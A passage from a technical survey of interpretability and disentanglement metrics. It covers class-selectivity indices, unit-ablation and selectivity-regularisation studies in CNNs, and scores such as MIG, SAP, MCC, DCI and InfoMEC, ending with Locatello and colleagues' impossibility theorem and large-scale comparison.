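The entropy fails in another way. Dividing by the sum of the correlations removes their overall strength, so the feature that fires on one image has the same entropy as the perfect detector. The perfect detector also does not have the lowest entropy. An image of class A cannot belong to the other nine classes, so the detector's activation correlates negatively with them, and these correlations count towards the total. The last feature in the table has an entropy of only 1 bit because it separates A from B and is uncorrelated with the other eight classes.

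Renzulli and colleagues trained their SAE on MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and their reports, and tested its features on 200 X-rays for each of 14 labels. The average entropy was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 for the raw coordinates of MedCLIP's output, which they took to mean that the SAE features were closer to responding to one thing each. However, they had picked this SAE from several configurations because it had the lowest entropy on the same images, so the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. If the 14 labels excluded each other, a perfect detector of one label would have an entropy of 2.85 bits, which is worse than either average. Real X-rays often show several findings at once, so 2.85 is not a target for this dataset, but the example shows that lower entropy does not always mean a more selective feature.

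They also had a medical vision-language model, MedGemma, describe what the images that activated a feature had in common. MedGemma then tried to use the description to pick out activating images from an equal mixture of activating and non-activating ones. For the SAE, 21 different descriptions led to an accuracy above 70%, compared with 2 for MedCLIP's raw coordinates. The SAE has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP's output has coordinates, so these counts don't show that a larger share of its features can be named. The distribution of accuracies is better evidence, because a larger share of SAE features than of raw coordinates had high accuracies. Many of the best descriptions combined several findings, such as an enlarged heart with fluid in the lungs. A feature like this would correlate with more than one label even if it consistently picked out one kind of patient.

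Among the trained SAEs, those with better reconstructions tended to have a higher average top-class correlation. Entropy fell as the features became sparser, but rose again past a certain level of sparsity. Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy are therefore only a partial guide to class selectivity. All these class-selectivity measures need labels, so other studies use label-free monosemanticity scores.

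### High scores without object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the measures on AlexNet, an early convolutional network (CNN) for image classification. They recorded the activations of thousands of hidden units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In one of its last hidden layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

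The number of classes explains part of this gap. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a unit that responds equally to ten of them and to nothing else has an index of 0.98 but a precision of around 0.1. In the earlier example with class means of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, adding ten classes to which the unit doesn't respond would raise the index from 0.64 to 0.90. Indices from a dataset with ten classes are therefore not comparable with those from a dataset with 1,000.

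A unit can also score highly on both measures and still miss most of its class. One AlexNet unit had an index of about 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarch images, so the threshold that gave this precision included only 5% of them. The unit's activation was zero on 72 Monarch images.

Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, which count both misses and false alarms. Recall is the share of a class's images that activate a unit above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that fall below it. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, and they choose the class and threshold that maximise it. The Monarch unit reached 0.82 out of 1. Yet for every unit they examined, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold belonged to other classes. They conclude that the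 network has no object detectors in its hidden layers.

That conclusion depends on how much we expect of a detector. Monarchs are fewer than one in 500 of the images. A threshold that caught 90% of them and only 8% of everything else would have an informedness of 0.82, but it would let through about 50 other images for each Monarch. Later layers can combine the strong evidence from a unit like this with evidence from other units, even though the unit is too imprecise to identify Monarchs by itself.

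The index's preferred class for a unit can also differ from the object people see in images that strongly activate it. Gale and colleagues generated such images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. For one unit, all the volunteers saw dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". This may be because many moderate responses can give a class the highest mean even when a few images from another class activate the unit more strongly. Among the units on which volunteers agreed, their answers matched the index's preferred class for only 19% in one hidden layer, compared with 95% in the output layer, where training assigns each unit to one class.

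### Negative activations and the choice of classes

The index assumes that activations are never negative. If the preferred class has a mean of 0.5 and the other classes have a mean of −0.3, the index is 0.8/0.2 = 4, although its maximum is supposed to be 1. With means of 0.3 and −0.5 it is −4, and with means of 0.5 and −0.5 the denominator is zero. The formula therefore can't be applied directly to most VAE features, which take both signs.

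To compute the index for units with negative activations, Leavitt and Morcos first subtracted each unit's lowest activation from all of its activations. This keeps the index between 0 and 1, but makes it depend on the single image that produces the lowest activation. With class means of 0.5 and −0.5 and a lowest activation of −4, the shifted means are 4.5 and 3.5, and the index is 0.125. Without that image, if the next lowest activation were −3, the index would be 0.167.

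Setting negative activations to zero avoids this problem and lets us apply the index to the two encoders for size s and brightness b. Suppose the classes are large discs (s above 0) and small discs (s below 0). Encoder A's size feature is active only on large discs, so its index is 1. Encoder A's brightness feature has the same mean on both classes, so its index is 0. Encoder B's feature u = (s + b)/√2 has a mean of 0.68 on large discs and 0.12 on small ones, which gives an index of 0.71. Its other feature, v = (s − b)/√2, also has an index of 0.71.

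The average index is therefore 0.5 for A and 0.71 for B, so the average favours the encoder that mixes the factors. With these two classes, a feature's index equals the absolute cosine of the angle between its direction and the size axis, so among all rotations of the two features, A has the lowest average and B the highest. The average counts partial information about size twice in B, and it includes a zero for A's brightness feature because the classes do not involve brightness.

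Which encoder scores higher depends on how the discs are labelled. With the earlier labels, A's best feature scores 1 and B's scores 0.71. Suppose we keep the same encoders but divide the discs into four classes: large and bright, large and dim, small and bright, and small and dim. Both of A's features then score 0.50, because each responds equally to two of the four classes. B's features score 0.76 each, because u responds mainly to large bright discs and v to large dim ones. The same issue arises with real images when a feature follows an attribute that several classes share, like the bird feature for markings on the head and throat in *Beyond Interpretability*.

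A selectivity score holds only for the inputs tested, because a unit may also respond to classes that were left out. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) gives the example of a neuron in a human patient that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 other images would also have activated the neuron. The paper avoided this uncertainty in its own experiments by using artificial patterns simple enough to test every possible input, which is impossible with photographs or text.

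### Removing selective units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues directly tested whether selective units matter to a network's performance. They trained three kinds of image classifier: a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time by holding its activation at zero for every input, and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. They then compared this increase with the unit's selectivity index.

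If networks relied on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage. For the digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had very little effect. For the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. There was no sign that selective units were more important in the ImageNet network either.

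The index is low for a unit with a little information about many classes, but such units might be the important ones. Morcos and colleagues checked this by replacing the index with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class and counts information about several classes. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage. They concluded that selective units may not be necessary for good performance and might even harm it. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for simpler properties of an image.

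Some of their evidence that selectivity may be harmful came from batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations using statistics from each batch of inputs. Networks trained with it had less selective feature maps and were more robust to the removal of units. These maps also carried more mutual information about the classes, which suggests that the technique spreads information about each class over more units. But batch normalisation changes several things at once, so this comparison can't show that lower selectivity made the networks more robust.

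### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides most of what a selective unit does. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18), each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. After removing each unit, they measured the change in accuracy for each class.

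One unit in the AlexNet trained on scenes responded mainly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only about 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

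Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But for the class that suffered most from each removal, the loss tended to be larger when the unit was more selective. The two studies agree on the measurements but differ on which loss should define a unit's importance. The result from Morcos and colleagues is useful for shrinking a network while keeping its average accuracy, but it would be a bad guide if the network needs to recognise a particular class, such as bedrooms.

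A further experiment tested whether the index identifies the class that a unit matters to most. A simple classifier, trained on the units of three networks, used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. On the units of two other networks, it was right for 38% of them, far more than guessing among 365 classes would achieve. Correlation with the network's predicted class probabilities and alignment with labelled visual concepts predicted the class about equally well. A label derived from class selectivity is therefore a useful but unreliable hint about a unit's role.

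The damage adds up when several units are removed. Removing the five units whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units at random had a negligible effect. The researchers chose these units by the damage their removal caused, not by their selectivity, so the experiment shows that a class depends heavily on a small group of units, but not that those units are selective.

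Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing a single unit affects classes differently from removing a random direction. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and reversed the rotation. This removes a mixture of units, just as removing u from encoder B removes a mixture of size and brightness. Removing single units caused larger losses in particular classes than removing these random directions. In the networks they tested, information about classes was therefore partly aligned with individual units.

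Training affects how strong this alignment is. In a network trained with dropout, which randomly silenced half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing any one unit after training did much less damage to accuracy on any class. That layer also had far fewer units that matched a labelled concept, and the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower. Within one network, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered for most classes, some that mattered only for specific classes, and some whose removal made no difference.

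### Training for or against selectivity

Ablating one unit at a time, like the removal test for SAE features, can miss information that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Amjad and others in which removing one unit at a time made selectivity look unimportant, while removing many units in succession suggested that it helped. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needs to develop selective units, because it removes units from a network that has already learned to rely on them.

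Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the selectivity during training. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, and included the result in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity index).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Training can adjust the weights to change the index because the index is differentiable. Precision could not be used this way because it involves ranking images. The experiments excluded the output layer, whose units have to be selective. For each value of α, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points.

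The table shows what happened when they penalised selectivity in three networks. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes.

| Network and data | Mean index with no penalty | Mean index with a penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.07 | First statistically significant loss |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2% lower |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5% lower |
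| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1% lower |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant difference |

A unit with an index of 0.22 has a mean response about 56% higher for its preferred class than for the rest. At 0.07 the difference is 15%, and at 0.01 it is 2%. The networks could thus classify nearly as well when the average unit hardly preferred any class. Leavitt and Morcos added Tiny ImageNet results in a later version of the paper. There, a moderate penalty even improved accuracy, though stronger penalties eventually reduced it, as they did elsewhere.

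Rewarding selectivity severely reduced accuracy. For ResNet20, the loss was already significant at α = 0.2, and accuracy fell to about 60% at α = 2 and about 30% at α = 5, where chance is 10%. Penalizing selectivity equally strongly, at α = −2, reduced ResNet20's accuracy by only about 0.5%. ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25% at α = 5.

The researchers tested two other explanations for this damage. The first was that the network had too few working units, because rewarding selectivity left ResNet20 with many dead ones. Retraining it with a leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of each negative value and so keeps units from dying, eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. The second was that units reached a high index by responding to very few images, like the unit for ten cats. But at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen by 5%, most units still responded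 to over 80% of the images. A plausible remaining explanation is that many classes share edges, textures and parts, so a filter that must respond to only one class is less useful for recognising the others.

They also restricted the penalty or reward to the first three or last three layers. Rewarding selectivity in either group immediately reduced accuracy, even close to the output, where we might expect selective units to help. Penalising it in the first three layers either improved accuracy or had little effect. Penalising it in the last three layers lowered accuracy for ResNet20 and, for ResNet18, raised it by less than half a percentage point over a narrow range of α. Selectivity thus seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

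These experiments show that an image classifier can perform well without selective units, but not that people would understand a network with low selectivity equally well, which is what matters when the index is a proxy for interpretability. The experiments also don't cover SAE features, so the damage from rewarding selectivity in the network's own units does not imply that selective SAE features are harmful.

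### Checking whether selectivity had only rotated

A network could avoid the penalty by storing the same class information in directions that don't line up with its units, much as encoder B does with size and brightness. The selectivity would still exist along those directions, but the index measures it only along the unit axes.

Leavitt and Morcos tested this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of activations recorded on the same images. It finds weighted sums of the units in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the units in the other. Because the weights can take any values, rotating one network's activations doesn't change the result. They used a version that converts the result to a distance, which is zero if one set of activations is a rotated copy of the other.

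Networks trained from different random starting points always differ, so the researchers measured a baseline, the distance between every pair of the 20 networks trained with the same penalty (190 distances). They then measured the distance between each of these networks and each of the 20 trained without a penalty (400 distances). The distances between penalised and unpenalised networks were significantly larger than the baseline for every penalty except the weakest one tried on ResNet18, and the gap grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should have been similar.

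CCA also ignores constants added to a unit's activation. A higher baseline lowers the index without losing information, as with the feature in the earlier table whose activation is 1 on class A and 0.9 elsewhere. A constant added after the ReLU therefore cannot explain the larger distances, but one added before it could, because it would change which values the ReLU cuts off. A larger distance shows that the activations differ by more than a rotation, but does not show that they contain less information about the classes.

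A second check tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity to other directions. The researchers used one set of images to find the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest mean index, then measured the index along the new axes on another set. If the penalty had only moved selectivity, this search should have recovered the same amount from penalised and unpenalised networks. It recovered less as the penalty grew, which supports the conclusion that the penalty had removed selectivity.

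In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered about the same amount of selectivity regardless of the penalty. Much of the selectivity near the output may therefore have remained in other directions. The search would underestimate the selectivity present if it missed the best rotation, although Leavitt and Morcos call the recovered value an upper bound. The rotation with the highest mean index also does not necessarily separate the factors. For the discs divided by size, that rotation would give encoder B.

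### Selective units early in training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked selectivity during training to investigate why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), dropped quickly over the next few, and then settled at a level that differed between layers. Removing single selective units did much more damage during the early peak than later. The paper concludes that selective units in these layers help the network start learning, and that those in a finished network are left over from that period.

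This would explain why they seemed unimportant when ablated in trained networks. It fits less well with the networks that Leavitt and Morcos penalised for selectivity from the start, which still learned to classify well, so the early peak may help training without being essential. Leavitt and Morcos also found that ResNet18 took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy with no selectivity term and up to 51 with moderate values of α, while for ResNet20 moderate values made no clear difference. The moderate values for ResNet18 include both penalties and rewards for selectivity, so the loss of selective units alone cannot explain the delay.

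## Disentanglement scores computed against known factors

Disentanglement scores compare a code with the factors that generated the data. They require factor values, such as a disc's exact size, and not just class labels such as "large". With these values, a researcher can collect discs that share a size and vary in brightness. The scores below take L features z₁, …, z_L and K known factors g₁, …, g_K. Most range from 0 to 1, but their scales are not comparable, and the same code can get 0 on one score and 0.71 on another.

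### Holding one factor fixed

A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a weight β, usually above 1. Its developers also proposed a score. In the first version, from *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), two images differ in a single factor, and a linear classifier has to work out which factor changed from the differences between their codes. The later version, now known as the β-VAE score, holds one factor fixed and varies all the others:

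1. Pick a factor k and generate pairs of inputs that share its value and differ at random in the other factors.
2. Encode both inputs of each pair and take the absolute difference in each feature.
3. Average these differences over a batch of pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict k from the averages. The score is its accuracy on new batches.

With encoder A, whose features are size s and brightness b, fixing the size makes the first difference zero, so the classifier is always right. With encoder B, whose features are u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2, fixing either factor makes u and v change by equal amounts, so the classifier does no better than chance and the score is 0.5.

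*Disentangling by Factorising*, by Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih, showed that a model can have no feature for a factor and still get a perfect β-VAE score. Their example β-VAE, trained on simple shapes, had features for horizontal position, vertical position and scale but none for rotation. When none of the differences in these three features was zero, the classifier could identify rotation as the fixed factor.

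Kim and Mnih proposed the FactorVAE score to correct this. It divides each feature by its standard deviation over the data, generates a batch with factor k fixed, and records which feature varies least. After many batches, it assigns each feature the factor that was most often fixed when that feature varied least. The score is the accuracy of these assignments on new batches. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses 800 batches of 200 inputs to make the assignments and another 800 to test them. The model without a rotation feature would now get about 0.75, because none of its features can be assigned to rotation without losing another factor. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) instead varies one factor and looks for the feature that changes most, and reports that this agrees better with visual inspection.

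Both scores depend on which feature changes least, but hardly on how much less it changes. If an encoder rotates size and brightness by 30° instead of 45°, fixing size leaves one feature with a variance of 0.25 and the other with 0.75. The feature with the smaller variance always shows which factor was fixed, so both scores are 1 even though each feature mixes the two factors.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) does depend on the amount. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, start from a feature's average value when factor i is set to g. They then also set the other factors to chosen values g′ and measure how far the average moves:

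PIDA = |E[z | do(gᵢ = g)] − E[z | do(gᵢ = g, g_rest = g′)]|.

PIDA stands for post-interventional disagreement. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of selecting inputs that happen to have it. The score uses the largest disagreement over all g′ for each g. It averages these values over g, divides the average by the largest disagreement possible when no factor is held fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. If size and brightness both range from −2 to 2, changing the brightness at a fixed size can move u by up to 2/√2, and changing both factors can move it by up to 4/√2, so u has an IRS of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Encoder A's size feature doesn't move when the brightness changes, so its IRS is 1.

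Setting a factor, rather than just observing it, matters when factors are correlated. Suter and colleagues give the example of 3D printers that can print certain shapes only in some colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the data although changing one does not change the other. A feature that follows shape perfectly will also correlate with colour, but its IRS is still 1. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that most of the other scores had weak or negative rank correlations with IRS, even when the factors were independent.

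### Gaps in information and prediction

The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no interventions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, measure the mutual information I(zⱼ; g_k) between every feature and every factor. For each factor they take the two most informative features and compute

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; g_k) − I(z_second; g_k)] / H(g_k),

where H(g_k) is the factor's entropy. Subtracting the second feature lowers the score of rotated codes. In encoder B, u and v carry equal information about size and equal information about brightness, so both gaps are zero.

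The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score uses how well each feature predicts a factor, rather than the information they share. Each factor is regressed linearly on each feature separately, which gives an R² (the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains). The score is the difference in R² between the two best features for each factor, averaged over factors. For discrete factors, a classifier's accuracy replaces R². Encoder A has R² values of 1 and 0 for each factor, so its SAP score is 1. Encoder B has values of 0.5 and 0.5, so its score is 0.

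The gap can be small even when no feature mixes factors. For example, if two features both equal the size, the gap for size is zero. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), which introduced SAP, acknowledges this and suggests grouping correlated features before computing the score.

A large gap does not rule out mixing either. Suppose size and brightness each take only the values 0 and 1, one feature equals 2s + b, and a second feature is constant. The first feature has a different value for each of the four kinds of disc, so it gives complete information about both factors. The second gives none, so MIG is 1. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) classes MIG and SAP as measures of completeness because they test whether one feature carries each factor, but not whether that feature carries anything else.

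MIG values also depend on how researchers estimate mutual information. In a VAE, a feature's mean usually carries more information than a random draw from its distribution. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes both versions and finds a lower MIG for the draws. When researchers estimate information for continuous features by sorting their values into bins, the result can change greatly with the choice of bins.

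### Matching features to factors

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one feature. It comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use as a score to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. The first step is to compute the correlation of every factor with every feature. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing π with the largest total absolute correlation, and the score is the average over the pairs. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes this for d factors and d features as

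MCC = max_π (1/d) Σ_k |corr(g_k, z_π(k))|.

Encoder A has an MCC of 1. In encoder B, every correlation between a feature and a factor has absolute value 1/√2, so either pairing of features with factors gives an MCC of 0.71. Rotating two independent factors by an angle φ gives an MCC equal to the larger of |cos φ| and |sin φ|, so 0.71 is the lowest value a rotation can produce. Encoder B therefore mixes the factors as thoroughly as a rotation can, even though its MCC is well above 0.

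Ordinary correlation detects only linear relations. For example, a factor that is normally distributed around zero has zero correlation with its own square. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) therefore pairs features with factors, trains a small network on half of the data to predict each factor from its paired feature, and correlates the predictions with the factors on the other half. Rank correlation is a simpler option that allows any steadily rising or falling relation. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) reports nearly the same MCC with rank correlation as with ordinary correlation.

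Some papers report a more lenient version. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes the "strong" MCC above from a "weak" MCC, computed after applying the best linear transformation to the code. The weak MCC of encoder B is 1, because a rotation recovers both factors. If a paper doesn't specify which MCC it reports, the score for encoder B could be 0.71 or 1.

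*ICE-BeeM* (2020), which introduces a method for learning such features, also uses MCC to compare training runs with different random seeds, and treats a high value as a sign that the learned features are stable. This comparison needs no labels, but two runs can score high by learning the same mixture of factors. The Amari distance requires the true mixing matrix. It measures how far the product of that matrix and the learned unmixing matrix is from a matrix that only reorders and rescales. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* extends the distance to nonlinear mixtures by using the Jacobians of the mixing and unmixing maps.

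### DCI and the importance matrix

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI in 2018 to report disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I) separately. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) restates and extends the method. A researcher trains a model, called a probe, to predict every factor from the whole code. The probe yields a matrix R, in which Rⱼₖ is the importance of feature j for predicting factor k, and each column adds up to 1. With a linear probe trained on features scaled to equal variance, the importances can be the absolute weights divided by their column sum. With a random forest, they come from how much each feature helps the decision trees predict each factor.

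To score feature j, divide row j by its sum to get shares Pⱼₖ. Its disentanglement is

Dⱼ = 1 + Σ_k Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ,

which is 1 if the feature matters for one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall D weights each feature by its share of the total importance, so dead features do not count. Completeness works on the columns, with

C_k = 1 + Σⱼ Rⱼₖ log_L Rⱼₖ,

and C is the average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

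Suppose a code has three features and the probe gives these importances:

| | Size | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each feature is important for only one factor, so D = 1. Size depends equally on two features, so its completeness is 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37, and averaging this with 1 for brightness gives C ≈ 0.68. Suppose instead that feature 1 has importance 1 for both factors and the other two features have none. Each factor then depends on a single feature, so C = 1, but that feature is equally important for both factors, so D = 0.

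D and C can be well below 1 even when each feature clearly has a main factor. For example, suppose one feature has an importance of 0.9 for size and 0.2 for brightness, and another has 0.1 for size and 0.8 for brightness. D and C are then both about 0.40. Features with a moderate D can therefore be fairly easy for people to label.

For encoder A with a linear probe, R is the identity matrix and D, C and I are all 1. For encoder B, the probe's weights on u and v have equal absolute value for both factors, so every importance is 0.5. No single feature corresponds to a factor, so D and C are both 0, but I is still 1 because u and v together contain all the information about the factors.

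### How easily a probe can use the code

A flexible probe might recover the factors perfectly even from raw pixels. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added explicitness (E), which measures how complex a probe has to be. They train probes of increasing capacity, for example deeper trees, and plot the prediction loss against capacity. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest loss it reaches, then

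E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline that ignores the code, and ℓ* is the best possible loss. Suppose capacities run from 1 to 5, the baseline loss is 1 and the best is 0. If the loss is 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at capacities 1, 2 and 3, the area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the denominator is 2, and E is 0.75. If the simplest probe already reaches its lowest loss, E is 1. This is the case for encoder B when the simplest probe is linear.

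The last addition is size, S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of features. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. With 10 features, I = 0.99 and E = 0.72. With 500 features, I = 1.0 and E rose to 0.93, but S fell from 0.7 to 0.01. Larger codes tend to be easier to use partly because a linear probe has more weights. SAE codes are larger still, so it would be misleading to compare their explicitness with a small VAE's without reporting S.

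### What InfoMEC repairs

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) presents InfoMEC, which is designed to correct several faults in these scores. MCC, SAP and linear DCI can miss nonlinear relations. Nonlinear DCI depends on settings such as tree depth, which researchers do not always tune, and MIG measures only completeness. InfoMEC reports modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). Modularity corresponds to disentanglement, and compactness to completeness.

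The first step is to compute Nₖⱼ = I(g_k; zⱼ)/H(g_k), the share of factor k's entropy that feature j removes. For continuous features, Hsu and colleagues estimate the information from distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids bins. After dropping inactive features, they compute for each feature the ratio of its largest entry to the sum of its entries:

InfoM = [meanⱼ(max_k Nₖⱼ / Σ_k Nₖⱼ) − 1/K] / (1 − 1/K).

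InfoC does the same for each factor across the features, with L in place of K. Unlike the gap between the top two values, the ratio depends on all of them. If a feature's values for four factors change from 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the gap stays at 0.3, but the rescaled ratio falls from 0.56 to 0.20. InfoE measures how much a simple probe, linear by default, reduces the uncertainty about each factor, and equals R² for continuous factors.

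If there are more active features than factors, InfoM and InfoC cannot both be perfect, because some factor must appear in two features. Hsu and colleagues give priority to modularity. Using two features for one factor can make sense, as when a code represents an angle by its sine and cosine so that 359° and 1° are close together.

The following table compares the scores on encoders A and B and on a third code that stores the size twice. A probe is assumed to divide importance equally between the copies. For MIG and InfoMEC, size and brightness are each assumed to take a finite number of values, and for IRS, a range from −2 to 2 is assumed.

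| Score | A: (s, b) | B: (u, v) | Size twice: (s, s, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| IRS | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MIG and SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| DCI: D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI: C | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoC | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |

The last column matches a comparison in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), which found that no intervention-based score penalised a code for spreading a factor over several features. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), a study of VAEs, ranks models by an average over several families of scores, including D, I and IRS. It omits an older modularity score that is high even by chance. All these values assume independent factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that correlation between factors alone can change MCC. This is one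 of several problems that appear when researchers test the scores on encoders of known quality.

### Why independence cannot pick out the factors

When factors are normally distributed, requiring features to be statistically independent is not enough to identify them, as Encoder B showed. The impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, extends this result to every continuous distribution with independent factors.

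The theorem concerns two or more independent factors g with a joint density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions f exist such that f(g) has exactly the same distribution as g, and almost everywhere every output of f depends on every factor. The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the value of a standard normal variable at that percentile.
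3. Apply a rotation (or reflection) that mixes all the coordinates. Independent standard normal variables remain independent and standard normal.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose size s and brightness b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a disc has s = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The corresponding normal values are 1.28 and 0. Encoder B's formula turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82. A disc with s = 0.5 and b = 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.18. The new features are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both factors. A decoder that first reverses f can produce the same images from them, so no one can tell from the images which pair generated them.

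The percentile steps are necessary because rotating uniform variables directly would make them dependent. When s + b is extreme, s − b has little room to vary. This dependence is why linear ICA can recover independent factors from a linear mixture, apart from their order and scale, if the factors are not normally distributed. The guarantee does not hold for arbitrary nonlinear mixtures.

Such a guarantee is called identifiability. Factors are identifiable under a set of assumptions if every solution that fits the data perfectly recovers them, up to stated ambiguities. The strictest version usually allows only changes of order and sign. A looser one also allows each factor to be transformed by its own invertible function, such as taking the logarithm of the size. The loosest common version allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors. Eastwood and colleagues connect these versions to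 their scores. With equal numbers of features and factors and a linear probe, D = C = I = 1 means that the code matches the factors up to order and sign. If only I and E are 1, and linear probes are the simplest probes considered, the code recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture, as with encoder B.

### The large comparison of 2018

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the methods of the time worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE with six regularisation strengths each, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds per combination. All the models had ten features and the same network architecture, so differences between them could be attributed to the training objective, the regularisation strength or chance. The researchers scored the models with six measures, including the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and D.

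On average, the random seed accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores. The choice of method explained 37%, and method and strength together explained 59%. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting. *Quantifying the Effects of Enforcing Disentanglement on Variational Autoencoders* (Peychev, Veličković and Liò, 2017) had already reported large differences between runs with the same β, and noted that the original β-VAE results had left out the lower half of the measurements.

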